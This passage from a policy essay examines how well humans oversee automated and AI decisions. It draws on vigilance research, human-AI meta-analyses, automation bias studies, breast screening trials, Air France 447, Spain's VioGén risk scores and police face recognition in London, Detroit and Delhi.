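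*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter, reports that detection of signals fell by about 10% after the first half hour and then declined more slowly. This drop is called the vigilance decrement, and a half-hour break fully reversed it. The chapter also reports that people detect fewer signals when events come faster, even if the share of events that are signals stays the same. So 400 alerts an hour would be harder for an officer to judge well than 100, even without growing boredom.

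Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, review 75 years of this research and find that researchers still dispute the nature of the decline. Tired observers may become less able to tell a signal from the background, or they may only become more reluctant to report one. An overseer who had only become more reluctant would also make fewer wrong changes, so she would do better under the formula.

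Mackworth's signals lasted only a moment, whereas a welfare file stays on the screen until the official moves on. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes this distinction for medical scans. The vigilance decrement is therefore better evidence about a grid operator watching live readings than about an official working through files. The low-prevalence effect matches the official's task more closely.

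### Why a second overseer adds less than expected

A second overseer catches more errors but also wrongly changes more right outputs, so adding one can raise or lower the total number of errors. Suppose each overseer misses half of the errors, either can change an output, and their mistakes are independent. At *e* = 10%, two overseers would miss 2,500 of the 10,000 errors instead of 5,000. They would also wrongly change 1,791 right outputs instead of 900, because each makes some wrong changes that the other does not. The total would be 4,291 errors, compared with 5,900 for one overseer. At *e* = 2%, the total would be about 2,450, more than with one overseer or none.

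The two overseers' mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because some errors are hard for anyone to spot. Suppose 4,000 of the 10,000 errors look right to anyone who reads the file, and each overseer misses one in six of the rest. One overseer alone misses 5,000. The second catches most of the 1,000 that the first could have found, but none of the 4,000, so the pair misses about 4,170. Adding the 1,791 wrong changes gives about 5,960 errors, slightly more than one overseer would leave.

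*Errors in visual search* (Li, Hulleman and Wolfe, 2024) measures how far errors recur by showing people the same images twice. If misses are random, the chance of missing a target both times is the product of the two miss rates, but if the image itself causes the miss, people will miss the same targets again. In an easy search for a letter T among Ls, the misses were almost entirely random. That result is encouraging for simple checks, such as comparing a date of birth with a rule, but not for reviewing a well-written file that omits the crucial fact.

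Biases that reviewers share can also cause errors. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students classified images of blood cells as cancerous or healthy. When only 10% were cancerous, individuals missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average, and majority votes of seven people missed even more. If each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, adding voters makes a wrong majority more likely.

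People also work differently when they know someone else is checking. In *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, participants who believed a crewmate was watching the same automated system checked it less often and were more likely to miss unexpected failures. Telling them they would receive feedback on their individual performance reduced the effect.

Hospitals have long required two nurses to check certain medicines. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* cites observations in which nurses carried out more than 90% of the required double checks, but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. In most of the others, the first nurse's information or behaviour influenced the second, and these checks did not significantly reduce errors. *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison that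 found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with two checkers and 2.98 with one. A reduction of that size may justify a second nurse for chemotherapy, but it is far smaller than two independent checks should produce. The EU's rule that two people must separately confirm a biometric match will probably also reduce errors less than expected if the second person can see the first one's answer.

### What the formula leaves out

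Deployers rarely have the numbers the formula requires. To measure *e* and *d*, someone must know the right answers to a sample of cases without relying on the system or its overseer. Appeals don't provide such a sample, because people complain when an agency wrongly refuses them money but seldom when it wrongly pays them. In some decisions, such as whether a parent is fit to care for a child, experts may not agree on the right answer.

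Averages can also hide an unfair check. An official might correct most errors that affect people like herself and few that affect others, yet still have an acceptable overall *d*. Gaube and colleagues warn that human oversight can introduce biases of its own. Many outputs are also not yes-or-no decisions, so an error can be partly corrected. An overseer who reduces a dose from ten times too much to twice too much may save the patient, even though the dose is still wrong.

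The three numbers also affect one another. Seeing the system's answer first may change what the overseer notices, so her *d* cannot be inferred from how well she decides without seeing it. A provider that knows a person will check every output may put less effort into reducing *e*.

The formula also counts only the case being reviewed. An overseer who notices that the triage tool keeps underrating diabetic patients can get the provider to fix it, which prevents errors in cases she will never see. Gaube and colleagues treat this as a separate layer of oversight, in which people study results over days or weeks and then redesign or retrain the system. When a system is wrong less than 1% of the time, a few people doing this work may prevent more harm than 625 people approving its outputs one by one.

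## How well people catch the errors of AI systems

Few studies measure both how many wrong outputs overseers correct and how many correct ones they wrongly change. Most compare the decisions people make using an AI system with those made by people or the system alone. The evidence suggests that people can catch an AI system's errors, but mainly when they have their own information about the case, know the job and are free to disagree. Assigning someone to oversee the system does not guarantee any of these conditions.

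### People and AI together, compared with either alone

The best-known pooled evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined 370 results from 106 experiments. The experiments measured how well people and an AI system each did a task alone, and how well they did it together. In nearly all of them, the person saw the AI's answer and then made the final decision, much as a human in the loop does.

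On average, people and AI together did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The gap between the combined result and the better performer's was −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07) in Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the scores. If scores follow a bell curve, the average combined result falls at about the 41st percentile of the better performer's results.

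When people were better than the AI at a task, people and AI together tended to beat either alone. In one experiment on telling bird species apart, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. When the AI was better, adding a person tended to lower its score. In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. This is probably because people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong.

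This is a problem for a rule that always requires a human. Agencies have most reason to buy software that outperforms their staff, but the staff's corrections are most likely to reduce accuracy when the software is better than they are. The losses also appeared in tasks where people made decisions, which make up almost everything Kumar's proposal covers. Results were better in tasks where people created something, such as a text.

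Most of those experiments used AI systems from before the spread of large language models, so they are outdated as evidence about the technology. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the review in October 2026 for generative AI only, with 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the first review. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.35).

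The second figure is less certain than the first because only 54 of the experiments also tested the AI alone. Excluding eight unusual experiments shrinks it to −0.20. AI agents also searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the human authors checked only 30 papers at each stage. But two collections of studies with little overlap found effects in the same direction, so the result is unlikely to be due to one generation of software. The update probably covers few of the newest models because it includes only peer-reviewed work.

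*Large language model influence on diagnostic reasoning* (Goh and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which 50 American doctors diagnosed written cases. Doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 76%, and those who could use only ordinary reference sources scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points more than the doctors without it. The doctors with GPT-4 gained very little from it, so their problem was mostly failing to use good answers rather than accepting bad ones.

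Gaube and colleagues describe three ways in which oversight can be effective, and treat having a human and a machine together outperform either one alone as the most demanding. The others are detecting the system's errors and taking over when it fails. An agency also doesn't know in advance whether its software is better than its staff on its own cases. If the software is worse, a human check could protect the agency from a bad purchase.

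### Following bad advice and ignoring good advice

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) divides the mistakes caused by automation bias into two classes. An overseer makes an omission error if she misses a problem because the system did not flag it, and a commission error if she acts on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people who have seen a system make mistakes ignore it even when it is right.

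Radiologists made commission errors, meaning they followed incorrect advice, in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), *Automation Bias in Mammography*. Twenty-seven radiologists classified 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced classified 20% correctly and the most experienced 45%.

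Biased recommendations can have a similar effect on hiring. In a University of Washington study, 528 people chose among job applicants with the help of simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, or with unbiased AI, they selected white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the recommendations strongly favoured one group, participants did too, up to about 90% of the time. The main candidates were equally qualified, so participants could follow a biased recommendation without rejecting a better applicant. People who know the job and can see a difference between candidates might be more likely to resist biased recommendations.

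For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as "job applicants" by doing timed sums and as "borrowers" by playing a game in which they could return money that someone had lent them. In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals then each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Their pay depended on how well one of the people they had chosen had done.

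One group of the professionals had no AI, the second had a "fair" system that left out gender and nationality, and the third had a "generic" system that used both and favoured men and Germans. People with the generic system received an explicit warning that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how much each characteristic had raised or lowered an applicant's grade, so the bias was visible.

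The professionals followed the generic system, which was discriminatory, as often as the fair one. Without AI, they had slightly favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair system and turned into discrimination against women with the generic one. The generic system also biased their choices against Italians, while the fair one did not remove their existing bias about nationality.

Yet even when the system rated one applicant clearly higher, these people chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following the advice, and those who had AI earned no more than those without it. Participants with AI therefore lost most of the benefit of its accuracy but still adopted some of its bias. Summarizing the work, EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes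 that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

A supervisor would find it hard to prove either failing in a particular case. Showing that a system misled an overseer requires knowing what she should have decided, and in hiring, the provider and the employer may disagree on what counts as fair. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) concludes that expert testimony is, for now, the only workable way to prove automation bias.

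### What governments have assumed

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, compared 41 policies from several countries with the evidence on how well people oversee algorithms. Some of the policies restrict decisions made without any human involvement, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require that human involvement be meaningful. Green found that all of them rely on people to judge an algorithm's output well and correct its mistakes, which the evidence suggests people mostly cannot do.

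Green also objects to the requirement on political grounds, because an agency can defend a dubious algorithm by pointing to the official who has the last word, then blame that official when the algorithm fails. The requirement may therefore make it easier for agencies to adopt bad systems. Green proposes that an agency justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and submit both to public review before deployment.

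Much of Green's evidence came from laboratory studies and older risk scores in American courts. His conclusion about human ability is too sweeping, since people do sometimes correct algorithms. But his demand for evidence is sensible, because nobody can tell from a policy whether a particular agency's staff will correct them.

*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the UK's Joint Committee on Human Rights, draws on more than 70 written submissions and ten hearings. According to Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026), the committee found that a human in the loop should not be enough if that person lacks the information or independence to scrutinise the result. This is more useful than a general doubt about human ability because a supervisor can check what an official sees on her screen and whether her managers punish her for disagreeing.

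### A hotline with the wrong scores

The most encouraging study of public decisions comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. When someone phones to report that a child may be neglected or abused, a call worker decides whether the county should investigate. Since August 2016, software has used public records to give most reports a risk score from 1 to 20. If the score for the risk that the county will remove the child from home is 18 or more, the software labels an investigation "mandatory", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to decline it.

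For a time, a fault in the software made some database queries return zeros instead of the real figures, so workers saw scores that were too low or too high, though often only slightly. De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated the correct scores and analysed 11,802 reports. It would be unethical to run this as an experiment because it would mean deliberately giving child protection staff false scores.

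The workers considered more than the score on the screen. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and around 30% of the rest. The results supported their decisions, as the county opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others. For families that should have been classed as "mandatory", workers were about equally likely to investigate whatever score was displayed, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

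They were less good at rejecting scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of the reports that were wrongly labelled mandatory. That is less than the 66% they investigated of all reports with that label, but more than the 45% they investigated overall. Needing a supervisor's approval may have discouraged them from declining to investigate.

The workers probably did not notice that the scores were wrong. They had the call and the original records, which still contained the correct figures, and they gave the score only some weight. This protected many families but did not expose the fault, which the county discovered only some time after it began using the software. A human in the loop can therefore correct many individual decisions without the supervisor or the provider learning what is wrong with the system.

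### Breast screening in Sweden

The MASAI trial tested AI in ordinary breast screening, with more than 105,000 women at four Swedish sites between April 2021 and December 2022. Half of the women received the standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. For the other half, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read examinations with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.

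Radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, with 44% fewer readings. False alarms rose from 1.4% to 1.5%. It remained unclear whether the extra cancers mattered, because screening can find tumours that would never have caused harm.

Gommers and colleagues published the trial's main results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. They compared rates of interval cancers, which appear after a clear result and before the next screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. The difference could be chance, but the trial was large enough to show that AI-supported reading was not meaningfully worse. Of all the cancers found at screening or in the interval before the next one, screening caught 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it. It correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

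This randomised trial is much stronger evidence than a laboratory test because it followed real patients for two years. But no group had AI alone, so the trial can't show how many of the software's mistakes the radiologists caught, or whether they improved on its results. It compared people using AI with people alone, and the pooled studies also find gains in that comparison. The benefit also came with fewer human checks, because most mammograms went to one reader instead of two. A law requiring two people to approve every result would have prevented that reduction.

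### What the successful settings had

The hotline workers had information from outside the software, whereas the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment saw only the six applicant characteristics that the generic system used. Someone in that position can reject a recommendation because she dislikes it, but she has little chance of knowing that it is wrong. The welfare official who sees a name, a recommendation and a one-line reason has even less chance.

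The call workers had also learned the job before the software arrived, so they could read the raw records without it. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later, who have always had a score, would do as well. They think having time to inspect the records probably also contributed to the good results, although a retrospective study can't separate these causes.

Incentives also mattered. In the hiring and lending experiment, the discriminatory systems were more accurate than the others (about 91% against 85%) because gender and nationality helped predict how the applicants had done. Participants who wanted to earn more therefore had a reason to accept the discrimination. In interviews afterwards, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and did not want to challenge its guidelines. Training such people to recognise bias would achieve little,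 because they had already been warned about it and lacked the independence that the British committee asks for.

In Sweden, the software and the radiologists did partly different jobs. The software sorted the examinations and sent the most suspicious ones to a second reader. Errors are less rare in those examinations, and people are more likely to notice them. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that dividing the work between people and AI was associated with better results, even compared with the better of the two working alone. Their comparison doesn't establish that dividing the work caused the better results, because experiments that divide the work may differ in other ways.

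People can miss an AI system's errors even when they have their own evidence. In Dratsch's study, the radiologists had the mammograms and years of practice, but most of them still followed the wrong suggestions. Radiologists in the MASAI trial probably made some mistakes of the same kind, but the overall result was good because the software's marks were right often enough to outweigh them. With worse software, the same radiologists might have done worse than they would have alone.

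### Explanations, training and warnings

Providers often suggest that AI systems should explain their outputs so that overseers can judge them, but the evidence that this helps is mixed. Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis. In the 2026 update, they were associated with a larger improvement over people working alone, but that analysis tested many factors one at a time without correcting for the number of comparisons. A general improvement also doesn't show that people became better at rejecting wrong outputs, because an explanation may persuade them to follow a system that is usually right.

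An explanation probably helps most when the overseer can compare it with something she knows. If the hotline software had listed the figures behind each score, a worker might have seen "previous reports: 0" for a family with many reports on file and realised that the data were wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues consider this possible, but suggest that workers might also have trusted the list and stopped opening the records. They mention an earlier study of Facebook's news feed in which explanations helped users to understand how the system worked but not to judge whether its output was correct.

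Training in how AI works is not enough either. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan (Qazi et al., preprint), 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six pieces of advice. These doctors scored 73%, while those with unaltered advice scored 85%. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training reduced the effect of the errors.

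Practice with a system that makes errors looks more promising. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated industrial plant with an automatic aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had been given wrong diagnoses during training checked the aid's later advice more thoroughly than those who had only been told that it could fail, though some still didn't check enough. The experiment is old and small, but it concerns human habits more than any particular technology. It supports AESIA's idea of testing doctors with planted errors rather than giving them more slide presentations.

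HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that bias in the University of Washington's hiring experiment fell by 13% when participants first took a test meant to detect unconscious associations. This modest reduction came right after the test and may fade over a working week. Despite the Joint Research Centre's explicit warning, people followed the discriminatory system no less than the fair one. A provider that uses an on-screen notice to meet the AI Act's duty on automation bias may therefore change very little.

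### Losing the skill

An overseer who can catch errors today may no longer be able to in ten years. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about process plants and aircraft. Engineers automate a task because they think people do it badly, then ask people to check the automation. They automate the easy parts and leave the hard ones to the operator, who has to step in when something unusual happens but no longer gets practice from doing the ordinary work.

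Bainbridge also pointed out that the first operators of an automated plant can draw on skills they gained running it by hand. Their successors lack that experience and may cope worse with the same emergency. De-Arteaga and colleagues raise the same danger about new call workers. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, in which people rarely have to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training. Employers tend to spend less on it, because expensive training is hard to justify for something that hardly ever happens.

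A much-cited 2025 study suggests that doctors can quickly lose some of their skill after they start using AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, by Budzyń and colleagues, covered four Polish centres that had begun to use AI to highlight adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI.

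That drop would matter to patients, but lost skill may not be the whole explanation. The study was observational, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. More tellingly, their detection rate with AI in the second period was 25.3%, also below the earlier rate without it, so the patients or the working conditions had probably changed as well. Doctors may also have come to rely on the highlighting and looked less carefully when it was absent, a problem of attention that could disappear after a few weeks without AI. Researchers need to follow the same doctors for longer to learn how much skill they lose permanently.

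Most of the pooled experiments last about an hour, and Vaccaro and colleagues note that their estimates don't show how working with AI affects learning or the retention of skills. If people do lose skills by working with AI, those experiments overstate how well they will oversee a system after using it for several years.

### Air France 447

Kumar uses the crash of Air France Flight 447 to show how automation deprives people of the struggle through which they learn. The July 2012 final report from France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, supports him only in part.

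On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure its airspeed. Without consistent readings, the autopilot disconnected, as its designers intended. The captain was resting, and two co-pilots were at the controls. One of them pulled the nose up and kept it there. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

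The probes had been blocked for about a minute at most, and the aircraft could still fly. The crew never recognised the stall, although a warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The warning later stopped because the measured speed was so low that the computers treated it as invalid. When the co-pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the speed reading became valid and the warning started again, so a frightened pilot could easily have concluded that lowering the nose was making things worse.

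The crew were not prepared to take over, as Kumar says. The BEA found that neither co-pilot had been trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to follow the procedure for unreliable airspeed there, so they lacked a skill they had never been taught more than one they had lost through automation. The BEA also blamed the ergonomics of the warning, the lack of clear information about the airspeed failure and the breakdown of cooperation between the pilots. Loss of skill through automation was therefore at most one of several causes of the crash.

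This is a strange example to use in support of keeping a human in the loop. Once the autopilot had disconnected, the crew had a loud warning and full control of and responsibility for a working aircraft, but they still lost the aircraft. Taking over from a failed system is also the least demanding of the three kinds of oversight that Gaube and colleagues describe. The pilots knew that the automation had stopped, whereas an official whose software gives a wrong answer without warning doesn't know that there is anything to take over.

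The BEA studied 13 earlier cases in which similar aircraft had lost reliable airspeed readings, and the pilots had kept control in all of them. People are therefore a useful safeguard in this emergency, but a poor last line of defence, since a single failure killed everyone on board. The BEA criticised the existing safety model for assuming that a surprised crew would keep control of the aircraft and quickly work out what had happened. Kumar's proposal makes a similar assumption about the person in the loop. Within months of the crash, Europe's aviation regulator ordered airlines to replace most of the probes of that type, which made the emergency less likely without relying on anyone's reactions.

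## Police and military use, where the state supervises itself

An outside regulator can inspect a triage tool that a hospital buys. Police forces and armies are part of the state, so the same ministry may deploy a system, write its rules and decide what the public learns about it. These uses are also the closest to Kumar's wording, because they directly concern life, sovereignty and public order. Police and military systems already have "government supervision" if the term only means that the government is in charge.

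### Spain's risk scores for domestic violence

Spain's interior ministry has run VioGén since 2007. The system estimates how likely a man who has abused his partner or former partner is to attack her again, and the police base her protection on the result. In September 2026 it held 111,166 active and supervised cases, according to Baena's *En España hay 111.166 casos activos y supervisados de víctimas de violencia* (2026).

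An officer fills in a questionnaire, using what the woman, the man and any witnesses have said. The software gives each answer a fixed weight, adds up the weights and assigns a risk level. It does not learn from past cases. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by the algorithm auditor Eticas, explains that the designers set the boundaries between levels partly to match the resources available for protection, so a woman's level depends on police budgets as well as on the danger she is in.

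Officers can raise the level but not lower it. The current protocol, Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), lets them raise it when they see signs of danger that the questionnaire does not cover. The same one-way override would suit a triage nurse, but here raising a level can tie up officers. A woman at the highest level gets police protection around the clock, and the officers who guard her can't guard anyone else.

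Officers rarely use their power to raise the automatic risk level. A 2014 study found that they kept it in 95% of cases. Officials gave about the same figure ten years later, according to a New York Times investigation carried by The Star as *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), but they may have been repeating the old study. Eticas concludes that officers are delegating the decision to the system, but the figure alone doesn't prove that. Officers answer the questions that determine the level, so a worried officer can raise it through her answers, and one who thinks it is too high can't lower it.

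The New York Times looked at a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom VioGén had assessed. In 55 of them, the woman's risk level had been negligible or low. Those two levels covered 87% of active cases in 2021. If that share was typical, the other 13% of women accounted for 44% of the deaths, so they were roughly five times as likely to be killed, despite having more protection. The score does separate more dangerous cases from less dangerous ones, but it placed most of the women who died among those the police had least reason to watch. An officer looking at tens of thousands of low scores has little chance of picking out the few cases that will end in a killing.

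The 2025 protocol abolished the lowest risk level, "no risk appreciated", and acknowledged that some women at that level had later suffered serious attacks. The lowest level is now "low", and officers must reassess women at this level every 60 days, or every 90 if no court order protects them. The change removes a false reassurance but doesn't help officers find the women in danger. In March 2026 the regional government of Madrid demanded a review of the new protocol because three of the last four women killed in the region had been rated low risk (Comunidad de Madrid, 2026).

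El País' *El sistema Viogén ampliará sus indicadores de riesgo* (2026) reported that the interior ministry was by then planning new VioGén questions about attempted strangulation, attacks during pregnancy, digital abuse and threats to kill children. In December, after analysing dozens of murders and attempted murders, the ministry was still preparing the questions. It was a caretaker ministry by that point, so the next government will have to introduce them (Borraz, 2026, *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén*).

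Outsiders have had trouble checking any of this. Eticas offered the ministry a free, confidential audit, which the ministry never took up. Eticas then worked with a foundation for survivors of domestic violence, using public court records of killings and interviews with women who had been through the system. It admits that it could not reach firm conclusions without the ministry's data. It also found that people who had helped develop VioGén had written most of the studies of it. The psychologist in charge of the system declined to give AlgorithmWatch the exact formula, according to the article *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*.

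A team at Miguel Hernández University in Elche is now checking VioGén's predictions and testing whether machine learning would improve them. This is better than leaving the work to the developers, although the ministry is the team's client. The team's director told El Español's *VioGén 2.0, el nuevo sistema del Gobierno que 'blinda' a víctimas* (2026) that the ministry's one red line is that an algorithm can't decide alone. Officers who leave 95% of the scores unchanged still meet that requirement.

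The EU's list of high-risk uses, reprinted in Statewatch's *Annex I*, includes tools that assess a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime. VioGén computes a fixed sum of weights, and it is arguable whether that counts as an "AI system" under the Act. It might therefore fall outside the new duties because it is simple, even though women's lives depend on it.

### From alert to stop

Live face recognition puts a human in the loop twice. In London, the Metropolitan Police (the Met) uses it in these steps:

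1. Officers compile a watch list less than 24 hours before the cameras go on, and delete it afterwards.
2. The software turns each passing face into a set of numbers and compares it with the faces on the list.
3. If the similarity score exceeds a threshold that the police have chosen, the software raises an alert. A lower threshold finds more wanted people but also flags more innocent ones.
4. An officer compares the two pictures and decides whether to act on the alert.
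5. An officer in the street stops the person, asks questions and decides whether to make an arrest.

Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex watched six of the Met's early trials and published their findings in 2019. They could assess 42 matches. Officers rejected 16 as not credible and tried to stop the other 26 people, but lost four in the crowd. Of the 22 people they stopped, 14 had been matched wrongly and eight correctly. If the 16 rejected matches were also wrong, the officers identified 16 of at least 30 false matches, or about half. Fussey and Murray also saw a presumption to intervene, in which officers tended to treat an alert as a reason to stop someone rather than a suggestion to check.

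The Met preferred to count false alerts as a share of all faces scanned, which made the error rate about one in a thousand. Both figures can be right, because so few of the people who pass a camera are wanted.

The software has improved much since then. Between September 2024 and September 2025, the Met made 962 arrests using live face recognition and recorded ten false alerts, none of which led to an arrest (BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* (2025)). The cameras scanned more than three million people in that time, according to Big Brother Watch (2025), which campaigns against the technology. More than a quarter of the arrests concerned violence against women and girls, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025).

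The officers' check probably contributed little to this improvement. Officers stopped six of the ten people falsely flagged, so comparing the pictures caught at most four of the errors. They avoided the arrests by talking to people in the street. Eight of the ten were black, compared with about one in seven Londoners. Ten cases are too few to measure bias, and the result also depends on where the police send the cameras, but a force that wants to reassure the public should publish how many black people walked past them.

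Other forces make far fewer arrests for each face they scan:

| Deployment | Faces scanned | Arrests | Faces per arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met, fixed cameras in Croydon (six months) | over 470,000 | over 170 | about 2,800 |
| Met, all live use (year to September 2025) | over 3 million | 962 | about 3,100 |
| Hampshire (one year) | 406,001 | 26 | about 15,600 |
| Suffolk (three operations) | 82,590 | 4 | about 20,600 |

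The Croydon numbers come from Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion* (2026), and those for Hampshire and Suffolk from Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape*. Two of Suffolk's four arrests took place during a deployment that raised no alerts, so the cameras may not have contributed to them. The table omits the number of wanted people who walked past unnoticed, because no force can count them from its alerts.

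### Who supervises the British police

No British statute specifically regulates police face recognition. The Met follows its own policy, along with general rules on data protection and police powers. In February 2024, officers stopped Shaun Thompson and threatened him with arrest after the software misidentified him as his brother. He and the director of Big Brother Watch challenged the Met's policy in court. The High Court dismissed the case on 21 April 2026, holding that the revised policy put sufficient legal limits on the technology. But a police force can rewrite its own policy without Parliament's approval.

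UK Home Secretary Shabana Mahmood argues that police facial recognition already has a legal basis and that a new law is needed to make practice consistent. At a July hearing, the chair of a House of Lords committee asked her why she had let the police move from vans to fixed cameras before the law was ready (Biometric Update's *UK Home Secretary pressed over delays to facial recognition legislation* (2026)). By November the government was promising a law, mandatory independent tests for bias and an independent body that could pause deployments (Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*).

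That would be real supervision from outside the police, but a power to stop deployments would work only after something had gone wrong. Twelve rights groups want a judge or an independent authority to approve each deployment first, with a separate procedure for emergencies (Computer Weekly's *Civil society*). Hampshire carried out 20 deployments in a year, and a judge could easily have examined all of them. Fixed cameras that run on most days would be harder, because a judge would have to approve them for months at a time or review each application less carefully.

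The government is also expanding the uses of facial recognition cameras before the new law is in place. It plans to use them for "general immigration enforcement", according to Biometric Update's *UK plan to use LFR for immigration control tests limit of proportionality*, although the policing minister, Sarah Jones, said she would not expect them to find people with unpaid parking fines (TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws*). Officers who check matches can't object to the immigration use, because their job is only to decide whether two pictures show the same person.

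### Arrests after a human confirmed the match

An innocent person flagged by live facial recognition can tell officers on the spot who he is. Police much more often use retrospective recognition, which searches their databases for a face from recorded footage. A person matched this way may not know until officers arrive at his door. British forces carry out more than 25,000 of these searches a month, according to New Statesman's *Who polices policing AI?* (2026).

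In January 2026, Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer from Southampton, learned that a facial recognition search had linked him to footage of a burglary 100 miles away in Milton Keynes, a city he said he had never visited. Police handcuffed him and held him for almost ten hours. Thames Valley Police said its officers had compared the images themselves before the arrest, but it also told him in writing that bias in the software might have been to blame. He is claiming damages. In August, the UK's data protection regulator reported on audits of five police forces and made 107 recommendations. It found that the forces followed the rules better in live recognition than in retrospective searches, which attract far less attention.

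By January 2025 the Washington Post had counted at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States that followed a face recognition match. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family for stealing watches from a shop. Software had matched his driving licence photograph to a blurry image from the shop's camera. The police then showed six photographs to a security contractor who had seen only the video of the theft, and she picked out Williams. He spent about 30 hours in custody. In 2023 the same force arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking after the victim picked her out of a similar set of photographs.

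A human had confirmed the match in both Detroit cases, but the confirmation added very little evidence. The software searches a huge collection of photos for the face most like the suspect's, so when it gets the wrong person, it tends to find an innocent lookalike. Anyone who compares the two pictures will see the resemblance, including the second person required by the EU's two-person rule. Evidence of another kind, such as where Williams had been that day, would have helped. Detroit accepted this in a settlement with him in June 2024. Its officers may no longer arrest someone based only on a face recognition result, or on a photo line-up that follows directly from one.

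### Delhi's watch lists

Delhi Police has disclosed little about how it decides that two faces match. In 2022 it told the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, that it treats a similarity of 80% or more as a positive result. Below 80% it treats the match as false unless other evidence supports it, so a person with a poor match can remain a suspect. The chance that two pictures show the same person depends on the software, the image quality and how many faces the police searched, so an 80% similarity, like the triage tool's score of 80, does not mean an 80% probability.

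The force used face recognition at India's AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. It put 500 cameras at the venue and more than 4,000 AI-enabled cameras across the city, with 32 control rooms and over 20,000 personnel, some wearing smart glasses that could show alerts. Global Voices' *India's race to adopt AI sparks a deeper question* (2026) reports that the cameras compared faces with police databases of suspects, "repeat protesters" and people flagged over public order.

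Many people were involved in this system, but an officer who received an alert could check whether the face matched and had no way of knowing why the person was on the list, even if the reason was repeated protesting, which is not a crime. Delhi Police answers to the Union home ministry, so it lacked the usual division between the central government and the states, which could have provided a second opinion elsewhere in India. No Indian statute specifies when the police may scan a crowd, who may add a name to the list or how someone gets off it.

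Kumar's sentence would cover these cameras because they were there to protect public order. It would require a human in the loop and government supervision, and Delhi Police could reasonably say it already had both.

### Approval from outside: the EU's Article 5

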